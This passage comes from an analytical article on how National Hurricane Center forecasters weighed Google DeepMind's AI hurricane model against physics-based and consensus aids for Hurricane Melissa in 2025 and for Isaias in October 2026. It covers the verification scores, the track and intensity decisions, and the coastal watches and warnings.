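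Lowry also warned that AI models tend to smooth out rapid intensification. Two months later, Melissa put that to the test.

### Hurricane Melissa: where it would go

Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025, in weak steering winds and south of a gap in a ridge of high pressure. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), forecasters Cangialosi and Bucci noted that the GFS and an older regional model, HWRF, predicted Melissa would move northeast through the gap, while other models predicted it would stall or drift west. The forecasters examined the US, ECMWF and DeepMind ensembles and found that most members kept Melissa in the Caribbean. They then drew the official track between GDMI and HCCA.

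On the afternoon of 23 October, however, GDMI's track for Melissa jumped from the northeastern side of the guidance to the southwestern side, close to the ECMWF model, while HAFS moved the other way. The official track shifted less. Forecaster Papin explained in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) that it blended "the reliable HCCA and GDMI aids" and moved only slightly south.

The next morning's track was again roughly a blend of the two aids, as Papin wrote in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025). The forecast put a major hurricane (Category 3 or higher) over western Jamaica four days later, and Reinhart puts its error at only 11 nautical miles. That accuracy was partly luck, since NHC's average five-day error for Melissa was around 100 nautical miles, about half the usual figure.

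On 25 October, GDMI and ECMWF's AI model forecast that Melissa would move west or even slightly south of west, while two physics-based models, the main ECMWF model and HAFS, had it drifting west-northwest toward Jamaica. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin gave "credence to the AI model solutions" because they had been the best guidance for track so far that season. The discussion is a little confusing, since it puts the AI models on the southern and western edge of the guidance and the new official track toward the eastern side. But the official forecast positions for the next two days were about 15 to 20 nautical miles south of those in the previous advisory, a small move toward the AI models. Over the following 18 hours, the center moved about 70 nautical miles west and 12 south, so the AI models had the direction right.

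The ensemble was also useful for showing uncertainty in the storm's timing, which a single GDMI track could not have shown. On 26 October, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 21* (2025), Papin reported that the DeepMind members' positions for the following Wednesday morning ranged from the sea between Jamaica and Cuba to the waters near the southeastern Bahamas.

According to Reinhart, GDMI was the top performer for Melissa's track. It was about as accurate as the official forecast or slightly better, and far more accurate than any other individual model.

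### The first Category 5 forecast from Category 1

Predicting Melissa's strength was the greater achievement. The table lists Melissa's winds at the time of each discussion, what the forecaster said about how strong the storms in the DeepMind ensemble were, and the highest wind in the official forecast. Category 4 starts at 113 knots and Category 5 at 137.

| Discussion (2025, EDT) | Forecaster | Winds at the time | DeepMind members | Highest official forecast |
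|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1, 21 Oct, 11 a.m. | Cangialosi, Bucci | 45 kt | Strength not cited | 70 kt |
| No. 10, 23 Oct, 5 p.m. | Papin | 40 kt | All 50 reach Category 3 or higher | 125 kt |
| No. 13, 24 Oct, 11 a.m. | Papin | 40 kt | All 50 reach Category 4 or higher | 130 kt |
| No. 16, 25 Oct, 5 a.m. | Berg | 60 kt | 41 at Category 4 or 5 after 60 hours | 135 kt |
| No. 17, 25 Oct, 11 a.m. | Papin | 60 kt | About 40 reach Category 5 | 135 kt |
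| No. 18, 25 Oct, 5 p.m. | Papin | 80 kt | Four-fifths reach Category 5 | 140 kt |

In the first forecast, Cangialosi and Bucci expected slow and steady strengthening. They stayed closest to HCCA and predicted winds of 70 knots for the morning of 26 October, but the actual winds were about 120 knots.

By 23 October the official forecast had changed completely, although Melissa was still a disorganized tropical storm with a tilted, partly exposed center. Papin predicted a Category 4 hurricane, which agreed best with GDMI, the DeepMind model's forecast. Some of the regional hurricane models predicted an even stronger storm.

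In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 16* (2025), Berg cited the DeepMind members alongside a separate statistical aid that gave a very high probability of a 55-knot increase in 48 hours. Six hours later, about 40 of the 50 members reached Category 5, but Papin wrote of being "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was too uncertain. NHC kept its forecast peak at 135 knots, the highest Category 4 value it can forecast in 5-knot steps.

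At 5 p.m. on 25 October, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025), Papin forecast that Melissa would strengthen within two days from a Category 1 hurricane with winds of 80 knots to a Category 5 with winds of 140 knots. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) says that NHC had never before forecast Category 5 for a hurricane that was still so weak.

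The share of DeepMind ensemble members reaching Category 5 had hardly changed since 11 a.m., so it can't explain why this happened at 5 p.m. instead, but other evidence had changed. The storm had strengthened by 20 knots, and an eye was starting to appear. The predicted tracks had drawn closer together, which removed much of the uncertainty that had held Papin back. The latest run of one version of HAFS also reached Category 5 in 48 hours. Papin described the forecast as favoring the stronger aids, naming HAFS and GDMI, "the best preforming intensity guidance thus far this year." The ensemble had made a Category 5 forecast plausible for at least several cycles, but Papin waited until the storm's development and a physics-based model also supported it.

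Melissa reached Category 5 by 5 a.m. on 27 October (*Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24*, 2025). It struck Jamaica near New Hope at about 1 p.m. the next day, with estimated winds of 185 mph (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update*, 2025). NHC's final report raised its estimate of the peak winds to 305 km/h (165 knots), according to The Weather Network's *305 km/h*. The highest forecast of 25 October was therefore 25 knots too low.

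NHC later slightly overstated its success. Cangialosi and colleagues write in the preview that the center gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica, and Reinhart's slides repeat the claim. But the 25 October forecast had Melissa peaking at Category 5 south of the island and weakening to Category 4 by landfall. On the morning of 26 October, Papin still expected an upper-end Category 4 landfall. The forecasters stressed that the difference mattered little to people in Jamaica because either category would be catastrophic, but it matters when judging the forecast's accuracy.

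The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all of the guidance, including GDMI, through 96 hours. The forecasters improved on the best model by combining it with other evidence.

The DeepMind model's success was not typical of AI models. ECMWF found that its own AI ensemble missed Melissa's rapid intensification altogether, while some members of its physics-based ensemble predicted it. Lowry's warning about smoothing was therefore right for ECMWF's AI ensemble but not for the DeepMind model. ECMWF's analyses, which supply the DeepMind model's starting conditions, also had Melissa's central pressure wrong by around 60 hPa after the storm had intensified. The DeepMind model's separate maps of storm strength may be why it did so much better despite such poor starting conditions.

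### How the wording changed

Forecasters were already relying on GDMI for track when Melissa formed. The official track in the first discussion lay between GDMI and HCCA, and on 26 October Papin was "once again blending" the two. Forecasters began relying on GDMI for intensity during the storm. The official intensity forecast was closest to HCCA on 21 October and closest to GDMI two days later. By 25 October, Papin was citing GDMI's record over the whole season to justify the choice.

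But the wording also depended on who was on duty. The strongest statements about the DeepMind model all came from Papin, who wrote five of the eleven Melissa discussions cited here. On the night of 25 October, Beven kept the 140-knot peak in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025) and based it on the regional hurricane models. Berg kept it too, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20* (2025), and neither forecaster named the DeepMind model. The forecast barely changed, so the omission is not evidence that NHC had lost interest in the model overnight.

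On 27 October, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025), Beven described the track as a blend of HCCA, the DeepMind mean and the other consensus models, and he followed the consensus trend for intensity. These forecasters therefore didn't move steadily toward the DeepMind model, and none of them based the track on GDMI alone. They usually paired it with HCCA. HCCA still didn't include GDMI in June 2026, so the two aids were probably separate pieces of evidence in 2025, although both depended partly on ECMWF.

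### Google's account and NHC's

Google's claims in 2025 were about the model's accuracy relative to other models. In October Ferran Alet, who led the model's development, told Nolan that it could give equally good warnings about a day and a half earlier than previous physics-based models. Alet also said the developers hoped to "enhance the human forecasters." Neither statement is evidence of how much earlier or better NHC's own warnings became.

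NHC also credited other models. In the preview, Cangialosi and colleagues call the DeepMind model "very useful," but they attribute forecasters' greater confidence in aggressive intensity forecasts to both better regional hurricane models and the new AI ensembles. That matches Papin's reasoning on 25 October. Hogsett told the National Weather Service interviewer that the AI models had identified Melissa's likely track and intensity very early, but that traditional models had done better in other cases.

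News reports tended to give the DeepMind model more of the credit. Michigan Public singled it out for getting Melissa's path and strength right when other models disagreed, but didn't mention GDMI's abrupt shift on 23 October or the regional models that also predicted a Category 5. In Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), Lowry wrote that NHC's track forecasts usually suffer when the GFS has a bad year, but held up in 2025 even though the GFS's errors were the largest in 20 years. Lowry thought the DeepMind model was the likely reason. That's plausible, but forecasters also had HCCA and the ECMWF models, and they had learned early in the season to discount the GFS.

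Franklin called the DeepMind model the best guidance of the year but had a reservation about relying on it. Franklin told Michigan Public that it is "something like a black box" to a forecaster, because nobody can see how it arrived at its answer. In the Melissa discussions, the forecasters supplied the physical reasoning themselves. On 25 October, Papin attributed the predicted westward track to a narrow ridge of high pressure north of the storm, and cited the AI models for a finer detail, that Melissa might move slightly south of west.

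## The 2025 scores and the months before Isaias

Melissa was only one storm, and forecasters needed GDMI's record over many storms to decide how far to trust it a year later. NHC published that record on 30 March 2026. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the official forecasts of 2025 with the main aids. At each lead time, it included only the cases for which every aid in the comparison had a forecast, so no model could score better by missing the difficult ones.

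### Track errors in 2025

These are the average track errors for the Atlantic, in nautical miles. They leave out the season's first two storms, which came before GDMI was available.

| Lead time | GDMI | Official forecast | HCCA | TVCA | ECMWF main model | HAFS (version A) | GFS | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 19.6 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 27.4 | 26.8 | 193 |
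| 24 h | 26.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 170 |
| 36 h | 34.8 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 155 |
| 48 h | 41.4 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 71.9 | 78.9 | 135 |
| 60 h | 50.8 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 96.7 | 117 |
| 72 h | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 102.7 | 107.1 | 128.6 | 103 |
| 96 h | 111.7 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 126.2 | 145.3 | 221.3 | 78 |
| 120 h | 173.1 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 174.5 | 180.2 | 362.3 | 59 |

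GDMI had the smallest error at every lead time through 96 hours. Its advantage over the official forecast was greatest between 24 and 72 hours, when its errors were 15 to 18% smaller. The two had nearly equal errors at 96 hours, and at 120 hours GDMI was slightly worse than both the official forecast and HCCA.

Cangialosi and colleagues write that GDMI "slightly outperformed" NHC from 12 to 72 hours, but its advantage at 72 hours was more than slight. Its track error was 15 nautical miles, or 18%, smaller than the official forecast's. For comparison, NHC's own track errors in 2025 were 5 to 14% below their average for the previous five years, which was a good result. GDMI's advantage looks smaller in the skill scores, which measure each forecast against the naive baseline. At 72 hours GDMI had a skill of 77% and the official forecast 72%, but the baseline's error was almost 300 nautical miles,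 so those five points amount to 15 miles.

The five-day scores are the least reliable. Only storms that last at least five days after a forecast contribute to them, and by the 18-hour rule that DeMaria and colleagues use, the 59 forecasts count as only about 20 independent ones. The official five-day forecasts placed storms, on average, 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast, which accounts for a large part of their total error. The errors mostly point the same way, as one would expect if a few storms supplied most of the cases. The differences between GDMI, HCCA and the official forecast at five days are too small to rank them.

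The pattern was reversed in the eastern Pacific, where GDMI was about as accurate as the official forecast through 36 hours and more accurate after that. Its error was 57 nautical miles at 96 hours, against 78 for the official forecast, and 87 against 112 at 120 hours. GDMI had these smaller errors even though NHC's own forecasts there set accuracy records at every lead time from 24 hours on. The comparison does leave out the first five storms, however, and has only 49 cases at five days. Together, the results from the two oceans are good evidence that GDMI's tracks were at least as accurate as NHC's, but they differ on the lead times at which GDMI was better.

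### Why the lead over the GFS was so large

Before NHC released these scores, much of the press coverage relied on a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. The analysis gave average five-day errors of 165 nautical miles for the DeepMind model and 360 for the GFS, according to aggregoctt's *Google’s new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season*. TechSpot reported that the DeepMind model had also beaten the official forecasts and the consensus aids, and Gizmodo suggested it might be time to start phasing out physics-based models.

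McNoldy's numbers were close to NHC's final figures of 173 nautical miles for the DeepMind model and 362 for the GFS. But the comparison is a misleading measure of what the DeepMind model added, because the GFS had the largest five-day error of any model in NHC's table. NHC's forecasters had an error of 168.5, so they beat the GFS by slightly more than the DeepMind model did. The main ECMWF model, which is physics-based, had an error only about one nautical mile larger than GDMI's, and the mean of the GFS's own ensemble had an error of 192.

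The GFS's errors were large partly because it forecast Melissa to turn away too early, before reaching Jamaica. Melissa raised the model's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20 to 30% at four to seven days, according to NOAA figures that Michael Lowry presented for Local 10 in June 2026. Without Melissa, the five-day error would still be about 280 to 300 nautical miles, so the GFS did badly on other storms too.

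GDMI could beat the GFS by a wide margin and NHC by only a small one because NHC's forecasters can disregard a model that is doing badly. They also had GDMI's forecasts, and whenever they moved the official track toward GDMI and GDMI was right, the official forecast improved and GDMI's lead shrank. Because the forecasters were already using GDMI, the scores can't show how NHC would have done without it.

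The case for phasing out physics-based models is even weaker, because HCCA had the smallest five-day error in the Atlantic and did not include GDMI in 2025.

### Intensity errors in 2025

For intensity, GDMI and the official forecast were practically tied. The errors here are in knots.

| Lead time | GDMI | Official forecast | HCCA | HAFS (version A) | ECMWF main model | GFS | Number of forecasts |
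|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 195 |
| 24 h | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 174 |
| 36 h | 11.2 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 156 |
| 48 h | 12.3 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 137 |
| 60 h | 13.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 28.1 | 23.1 | 119 |
| 72 h | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 104 |
| 96 h | 17.3 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 30.5 | 78 |
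| 120 h | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 35.3 | 32.2 | 59 |

Lowry wrote in June that the DeepMind model had beaten the official intensity forecast at most lead times. In NHC's table, it did so at three of the eight, by less than one knot each time, and tied at a fourth. NHC forecasts winds in steps of 5 knots, so differences this small matter little. The comparison with HAFS is more impressive because HAFS runs on a grid more than ten times finer near the storm, yet GDMI had smaller errors at every lead time except 120 hours, where the errors were almost equal.

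All of these errors were large for a modern season. NHC's errors were 40 to 50% above their five-year average for forecasts of 60 hours or more, mainly because so many storms intensified rapidly. In the eastern Pacific, where intensity was easier to predict, the official forecast beat GDMI at all eight lead times.

GDMI was not especially good at predicting rapid intensification. In the preview of their report, Cangialosi and colleagues found that NHC's forecasts had the highest critical success index for the storms that intensified rapidly in 2025. GDMI scored about the same as HWRF, the older regional hurricane model. The full ensemble did better than its mean. Lowry reported that in a test by Mark DeMaria, the ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but struggled at shorter lead times.

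### A strong record, but a short one

Bryan Norcross, a hurricane specialist at FOX Weather who had a small role in designing the model's public display, thought that for most of 2025 nobody knew how much weight to give the model. He wrote in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (2026) that "now that there's a track record," the plan was to combine it with other models. Wallace Hogsett told the National Weather Service that NHC had spent 2024 and 2025 learning and building trust, and was now ready to begin incorporating the new models.

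That track record included little from the Gulf, which Isaias would later threaten. None of the five Atlantic hurricanes of 2025 crossed the Gulf, and Reinhart notes that none struck the United States, for the first time since 2015. The only named storm in the Gulf was Barry, which hit Mexico and was one of the two storms that came too early for the comparison. The tests described in the *Nature* paper covered storms worldwide from 2023 and 2024, so the model had been tested in regions like the Gulf, but NHC's forecasters had not yet seen its live forecasts for a Gulf hurricane.

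Google also updated its storm-tracking program in September 2025, so the season's averages mix results from two versions. Lowry thought the update had improved the forecasts before Melissa. NOAA said in a 2026 presentation that the best model often varies from season to season, partly because models change. HCCA had a longer record. From 2023 to 2025 it was among the best Atlantic track aids, along with TVCA and the Florida State superensemble, and in 2025 it beat the other main consensus aids at every lead time. A forecaster who paired GDMI with HCCA was therefore combining the previous year's best single model with the most reliable combination of the others.

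GDMI beat the official Atlantic track forecast at seven of eight lead times in 2025, but the National Hurricane Center's public statements were slow to reflect this. In June 2026 the center still told users of its model list that official forecasts have smaller errors, on average, than any individual model, and Hogsett said much the same. This was a fair summary of the years before 2025.

### GDMI joins the consensus aids

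The work CIRA reported in April 2026 covered the simple consensus aids as well as HCCA. By 1 June, NHC had added GDMI to the simple aids, including TVCA. GDMI was also one of eight members of the intensity consensus, IVCN, and one of seven members of RVCN, which predicts how far a storm's strong winds extend.

NHC took longer to add GDMI to HCCA, probably because HCCA learns its weights from past forecasts and GDMI had less than one full season of live forecasts. NHC hasn't given a reason. It added GDMI to HCCA between June and 22 October, which may have been before or after forecasters favored the two aids for Isaias.

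If it was before, then leaning on both aids counted the DeepMind model partly twice. Suppose a forecaster gives GDMI a share *g* of the weight and HCCA the rest, and HCCA in turn gives GDMI a weight of *w*. Leaving aside HCCA's bias corrections, GDMI's total weight is

*g* + (1 − *g*)*w*

If the forecaster weights the two aids equally and *w* is a hypothetical 0.3, GDMI's total weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%, although the forecaster may think it is 50%.

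The overlap also makes the two aids agree more than the evidence warrants. Suppose GDMI brings a hurricane ashore 60 nautical miles east of the point on which all the other models agree. Without GDMI as an input, HCCA would stay at that point, and an even blend of the two aids would come ashore 30 miles east of it. If HCCA gave GDMI a weight of 0.3, it would move 18 miles east. The gap between the aids would shrink to 42 miles, and the blend would move to 39 miles east, even though no model had changed its forecast. A forecaster could mistake the closer agreement for independent support.

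Giving GDMI extra weight may be reasonable. In the *Nature* paper's tests, the best combination of the DeepMind model and the simple track consensus gave the model most of the weight. But the forecaster may not know how much weight GDMI is getting. A smaller overlap of the same kind certainly existed between GDMI and TVCA from June onward. An even blend of those two gives GDMI 58% of the weight when all six members of TVCA are available.

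### An ordinary forecast in August

Forecasters were using GDMI routinely by late summer. Adams's *Tropical Storm Iselle Forecast Discussion* of 24 August (National Hurricane Center, 2026) is a good example because little was at stake. Iselle had winds of 50 knots and was heading out to sea.

A ridge of high pressure over the southwestern United States was steering Iselle northwest, and Adams expected the storm to turn west-northwest as the ridge expanded westward. The official track was closest to HCCA and GDMI. Water of 29 to 30°C would let Iselle strengthen for 12 to 24 hours, and the predicted peak of 65 knots, just enough for a hurricane, was also consistent with both aids. After that, Adams expected wind shear, cooler water and drier air to weaken the storm.

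The track had hardly changed from the previous advisory, so in this cycle GDMI mainly supported a forecast that NHC had already made. The phrase "closest to" also doesn't establish that Adams started from the two aids, because a forecaster can draw a track for other reasons and then note which aids lie nearby. For Isaias, forecasters later used language like "leaning on" an aid, which is a stronger statement about how they reached the forecast.

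### The 2026 scores before Isaias

James Franklin's scores through 6 September again showed GDMI ahead of NHC. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that GDMI's five-day track errors, averaged over the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. In 2025, five-day errors averaged over Atlantic and eastern Pacific cases were about 134 nautical miles for GDMI and 143 for NHC, a difference of only 6%. The model's advantage at long range had apparently grown a great deal.

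Some of that growth may come from the mix of storms. The eastern Pacific had reached its fourteenth named storm, Norbert, by 10 September, while the Atlantic didn't reach its ninth, Isaias, until October. Pacific storms therefore probably dominated the average, and GDMI's largest five-day lead in 2025 was in the Pacific. This makes the 30% figure weaker evidence of how GDMI would perform on a hurricane in the Gulf than it first appears.

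Franklin's comparison also left out ECMWF's main model and its AI model. The main model had come closest to GDMI among physics-based models at five days the year before, so GDMI ranked first in 2026 against a smaller field. Google's citation for the *Nature* paper also lists Franklin as an author, but track error is the distance between published positions, which leaves little room for favoritism.

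For intensity, GDMI was again about as accurate as NHC, and HCCA was clearly the best aid that year. Forecasters in October therefore had reason to consult GDMI for track, where it had the best record, and HCCA for intensity.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September, showed why forecasters might still hesitate to follow GDMI from one cycle to the next. Lowell's expected track shifted well east in the last three days before its closest approach. GDMI had much smaller average errors than NHC's forecasts or any other model, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth, while NHC steadily moved its track east. Franklin judged that NHC had settled on the correct track sooner and been more consistent about the timing. Lowry explained in the same article that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness.

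## 6 and 7 October 2026: the models disagree and the forecast moves east

Isaias began as Tropical Depression Nine in the southwestern Gulf on the afternoon of 6 October. In six advisories over the next 30 hours, NHC moved the official track east and issued first watches and then warnings for the coast between Louisiana and Florida.

The public advisories and press reports show fairly well what NHC predicted. There is less evidence of how it used the models, because the texts of discussions 1 to 6 were not available. EconoTimes' paraphrases partly substitute for discussions 4 and 6, but there is no substitute for the other four, so it is unclear what the forecasters wrote about GDMI in them.

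### Advisories 1 to 3: a wide stretch of coast

The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (Cangialosi, 2026), issued at 4 p.m. CDT on 6 October, reported that the depression had winds of 35 mph and was drifting east at 5 mph, about 630 miles southwest of the mouth of the Mississippi. Cangialosi expected it to continue east to east-northeast for two days, pass north of the Yucatán Peninsula and become a hurricane on Thursday 8 October, and approach the northern Gulf Coast on Friday. No coastal watches or warnings were in effect.

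NHC's first forecast put landfall somewhere between New Orleans and Panama City Beach, at Category 2 strength, according to Klos (2026), in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*. Those two cities are about 250 miles apart. Klos added that the ensembles did not quite line up, because dry air and wind shear lay in the storm's path. (Wind shear is a change in the wind with height, which can tilt a storm and weaken it.)

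The DeepMind model's operational ensemble already gave the depression about a 90% chance of becoming a hurricane and a 45% chance of becoming a major one, meteorologist Matt Lanza reported that afternoon in *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast* (2026). In Google's larger, 1,000-member ensemble, 55% of members peaked as a major hurricane, but only 22% were still that strong at landfall. Lanza expected strong shear near the coast to weaken the storm on its final approach.

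Lanza described the model's track that day as heading for the "central Gulf Coast", a term Cangialosi's advisory used for the whole stretch from southeastern Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle. Lanza's description is therefore consistent with Meszaros's report that the model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start, but doesn't confirm it.

At advisory 2, issued at 10 p.m. CDT, the depression still had winds of 35 mph and was still moving east at 5 mph. Atmostorm's *Tropical Depression Nine* (2026), a page that republishes NHC data, listed official forecast winds of 60 mph for Wednesday, 85 for Thursday and 100 for Friday. NHC was therefore predicting a Category 2 hurricane before the storm had a name. Its intensity forecast was fairly close to the stronger models from the beginning, but its track forecast took longer to move toward them.

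The depression became Tropical Storm Isaias early on Wednesday 7 October. In advisory 3, issued at 4 a.m. CDT, it had winds of 40 mph and had sped up to 8 mph, now moving east-northeast. NHC expected the center to come ashore late on Friday or early on Saturday, between eastern Louisiana and the western Florida Panhandle, according to AP's *Tropical Storm Isaias forms, is forecast to become a hurricane* (2026). Neither that description nor Klos's is precise enough to show whether the forecast track had moved overnight. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had by then declared a state of emergency in 25 counties, although NHC had not yet issued any watches.

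### Two different storms in the models

The physics-based models predicted a weaker, slower storm that would strike near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster one that would strike coastal Alabama or the Florida Panhandle (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

Some forecasts from the two kinds of model still agreed fairly well. *Tropical Storm Isaias appears destined for somewhere near the Florida Panhandle* (Lanza, 2026) compared the DeepMind model on the evening of 7 October with what it called the tropical models, apparently the ones built specifically for hurricanes. The tropical models put landfall between Biloxi, Mississippi, and Destin, Florida, while the DeepMind model put it between Mobile Bay, Alabama, and Panama City, Florida. The two ranges shared about 90 miles of coast, from Mobile Bay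 to Destin.

A hurricane moves mostly with the winds around it. Early on 8 October, in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), Papin described the main influences on those winds. A ridge of high pressure east of the Bahamas was building westward and strengthening the southerly winds over the eastern Gulf. A trough (an elongated area of low pressure) was about to deepen over eastern Texas. Together they would turn Isaias north, so where it struck the coast depended largely on how far east it got before it turned.

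A weak, shallow storm moves mainly with the winds in the lowest few kilometers of the atmosphere. A strong storm is usually taller, so the winds higher up also help steer it. The National Hurricane Center had used this reasoning for Iselle in August, when it expected the storm to turn more to the west as it weakened and the low-level winds increasingly steered it. The models' tracks were shifting south for the same reason.

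For Isaias, the effect would have been in the other direction. The shear over the storm was about 20 knots from the west, meaning the winds aloft blew toward the east more strongly than those below. If a taller storm's motion picked up a tenth of that difference (an invented fraction), it would move east 2 knots faster than a shallow storm. After 48 hours it would be 96 nautical miles farther east, which is more than enough to shift a landfall from Mississippi to Florida.

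A storm moving at 8 mph travels 72 miles farther in 36 hours than one moving at 6 mph. While Isaias was still heading east-northeast, most of that extra distance would have taken it east. Papin expected the trough to draw Isaias slightly west after it moved inland. If a slower Isaias had still been over the Gulf then, it would probably have curved west before landfall and struck the coast closer to Louisiana.

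The predicted track may also have affected the predicted strength. Lanza wrote that the worst shear was over the western Gulf and that Isaias would encounter less of it as it moved away. Dry autumn air was moving south over Texas and Louisiana, and the warmest deep water in the Gulf probably lay along the predicted path. A model that predicted a track farther east, for reasons unrelated to strength, would therefore also have tended to predict a stronger storm.

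These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by rerunning the models with a stronger or weaker Isaias. They also fit the physics-based models better than the DeepMind model. The DeepMind model does not feed its predicted maximum wind into the next step, so a high wind speed in its output cannot by itself change the track. The storm in its simulated weather maps could still interact realistically with the winds aloft, because the network learned from maps in which real storms did.

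### Advisory 4: the track moves and the watches begin

Blake wrote the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026), published at 10 a.m. CDT on 7 October. An Air Force Reserve aircraft had found the center at 22.4°N, 93.6°W. The storm's winds had risen to 45 mph, and its central pressure had fallen by 7 millibars since the first advisory. Cangialosi had predicted "steady strengthening", but Blake predicted "rapid strengthening" over the next day or two. Blake also expected Isaias to turn northeast and then north on Thursday and Friday, somewhat sooner than in the first forecast.

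NHC moved its track east in this advisory, but the new track still lay west of both GDMI and HCCA, as EconoTimes reported. A blend of only those two aids would have run between them, where NHC had placed Iselle's track on 25 August. For Isaias, Blake must also have given weight to something farther west, which could have been the physics-based models, the previous official track or both.

NHC moved its forecast east, but not as far as the new guidance. This fits its preference for steady forecasts and was also a reasonable precaution. On the morning of 7 October, Isaias was a 45 mph tropical storm more than two days from land, and a large move east would have been awkward to reverse if the next model runs had shifted back toward Mississippi.

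HCCA's track was east of the official track, as one would expect if NHC had already added GDMI to its inputs. If all the inputs had been physics-based models with western tracks, HCCA would probably have had a western track as well, unless its learned corrections for past bias moved it east. This is only weak evidence that GDMI was included, since other AI models among the inputs could have had the same effect.

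Advisory 4 also contained the first coastal watches for Isaias:

- A hurricane watch ran from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida, a distance of about 250 miles.
- Tropical storm watches extended it at both ends, west to the Jefferson/Plaquemines Parish line in Louisiana and east to the Aucilla River in Florida.
- A storm surge watch ran from the mouth of the Mississippi to Yankeetown, on the west coast of the Florida peninsula.

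According to EconoTimes, NHC attributed these watches to the stronger and faster forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance. EconoTimes doesn't report that NHC named GDMI as a reason, but GDMI lay east of the official track, so it was very likely one of the forecasts NHC meant.

The storm's forward speed affected when NHC had to act. NHC typically issues a hurricane watch 48 hours before it expects the first tropical-storm-force winds (39 mph or more), because those winds make outdoor preparations dangerous. Blake thought they could arrive around midday on Friday, 50 hours after the advisory. If Blake had expected them 12 hours later, NHC could have waited until the 10 p.m. advisory to issue the watch, and people on the coast would have lost most of a day to start preparing.

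The predicted strength determined the kind of watch, because a storm expected to stay below 74 mph would have needed only a tropical storm watch. The eastern tracks were a reason to include more of Florida. The official track is a single line, but a watch covers every place where dangerous conditions are reasonably possible, so Blake could extend the watches to allow for GDMI's forecast without moving the track all the way to it. GDMI may have influenced the watches more than the track in this advisory.

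The surge forecast shows why the landfall location mattered so much. Blake predicted water 5 to 7 feet above ground from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, but only 3 to 5 feet between the mouth of the Mississippi and Ocean Springs. The deepest water would be near and east of the landfall point, where a hurricane's winds push the sea toward the shore. A 50-mile shift in the track could put a town on the other side of the storm and change the surge it faced.

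Advisory 4 had placed part of southeastern Louisiana under both a tropical storm watch and a storm surge watch, but some news coverage treated the forecast track of the center as the whole forecast. On 7 October, Gallinaro (2026) cited the official forecast in *Tropical Storm Isaias predicted to avoid Louisiana* and wrote that Isaias "does not look like a problem for Louisiana." This was a fair description of where the center was heading.

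### Advisories 5 and 6: from watches to warnings

Isaias was still a tropical storm when NHC published advisory 5 at 4 p.m. CDT, and around sunset Lanza thought it looked more ragged than it had all day. The DeepMind forecasts nevertheless pointed to a stronger storm than before. The chance that Isaias would peak as a major hurricane had risen from 55% the day before to about 75% in the 1,000-member ensemble, and from 45% to between 50 and 60% in the operational ensemble. Most of the tropical models predicted a peak of Category 1 or 2.

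Lanza reported that only about a quarter of the DeepMind members still had a major hurricane at landfall, and roughly half had a Category 1 hurricane or a tropical storm. GDMI could not have shown this range because it is an ensemble mean. Shear would increase throughout Friday as Isaias approached, but the storm would probably be moving north at 15 to 18 mph by then, which would leave it less time to weaken. Lanza advised people in Alabama and the Panhandle to prepare for the stronger possibilities.

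In advisory 6, published at 10 p.m. CDT, NHC continued to give greater weight to GDMI and HCCA, according to EconoTimes, and it was by then issuing warnings. The timing matches NHC's usual practice of issuing a hurricane warning about 36 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, since 10 p.m. on Wednesday was 38 hours before midday on Friday.

Papin wrote six hours later that a hurricane warning "remains in effect" from Ocean Springs to the line between Bay and Gulf counties in Florida, so NHC had issued it by advisory 6. The warning area was a little narrower than the hurricane watch at both ends, especially in the west, where it began about 30 miles farther east and left out Gulfport and Biloxi. This fits the forecast's move toward Florida, although a warning area also shrinks as the storm gets closer and the uncertainty decreases. The storm surge warning covered a much longer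 stretch of coast, from the mouth of the Mississippi to Steinhatchee, Florida.

In discussion 7, Papin described the new official track as very close to the one in advisory 6. The new track crossed the coast near 87.6°W, in Alabama just west of the Florida line, so the advisory 6 track probably crossed nearby.

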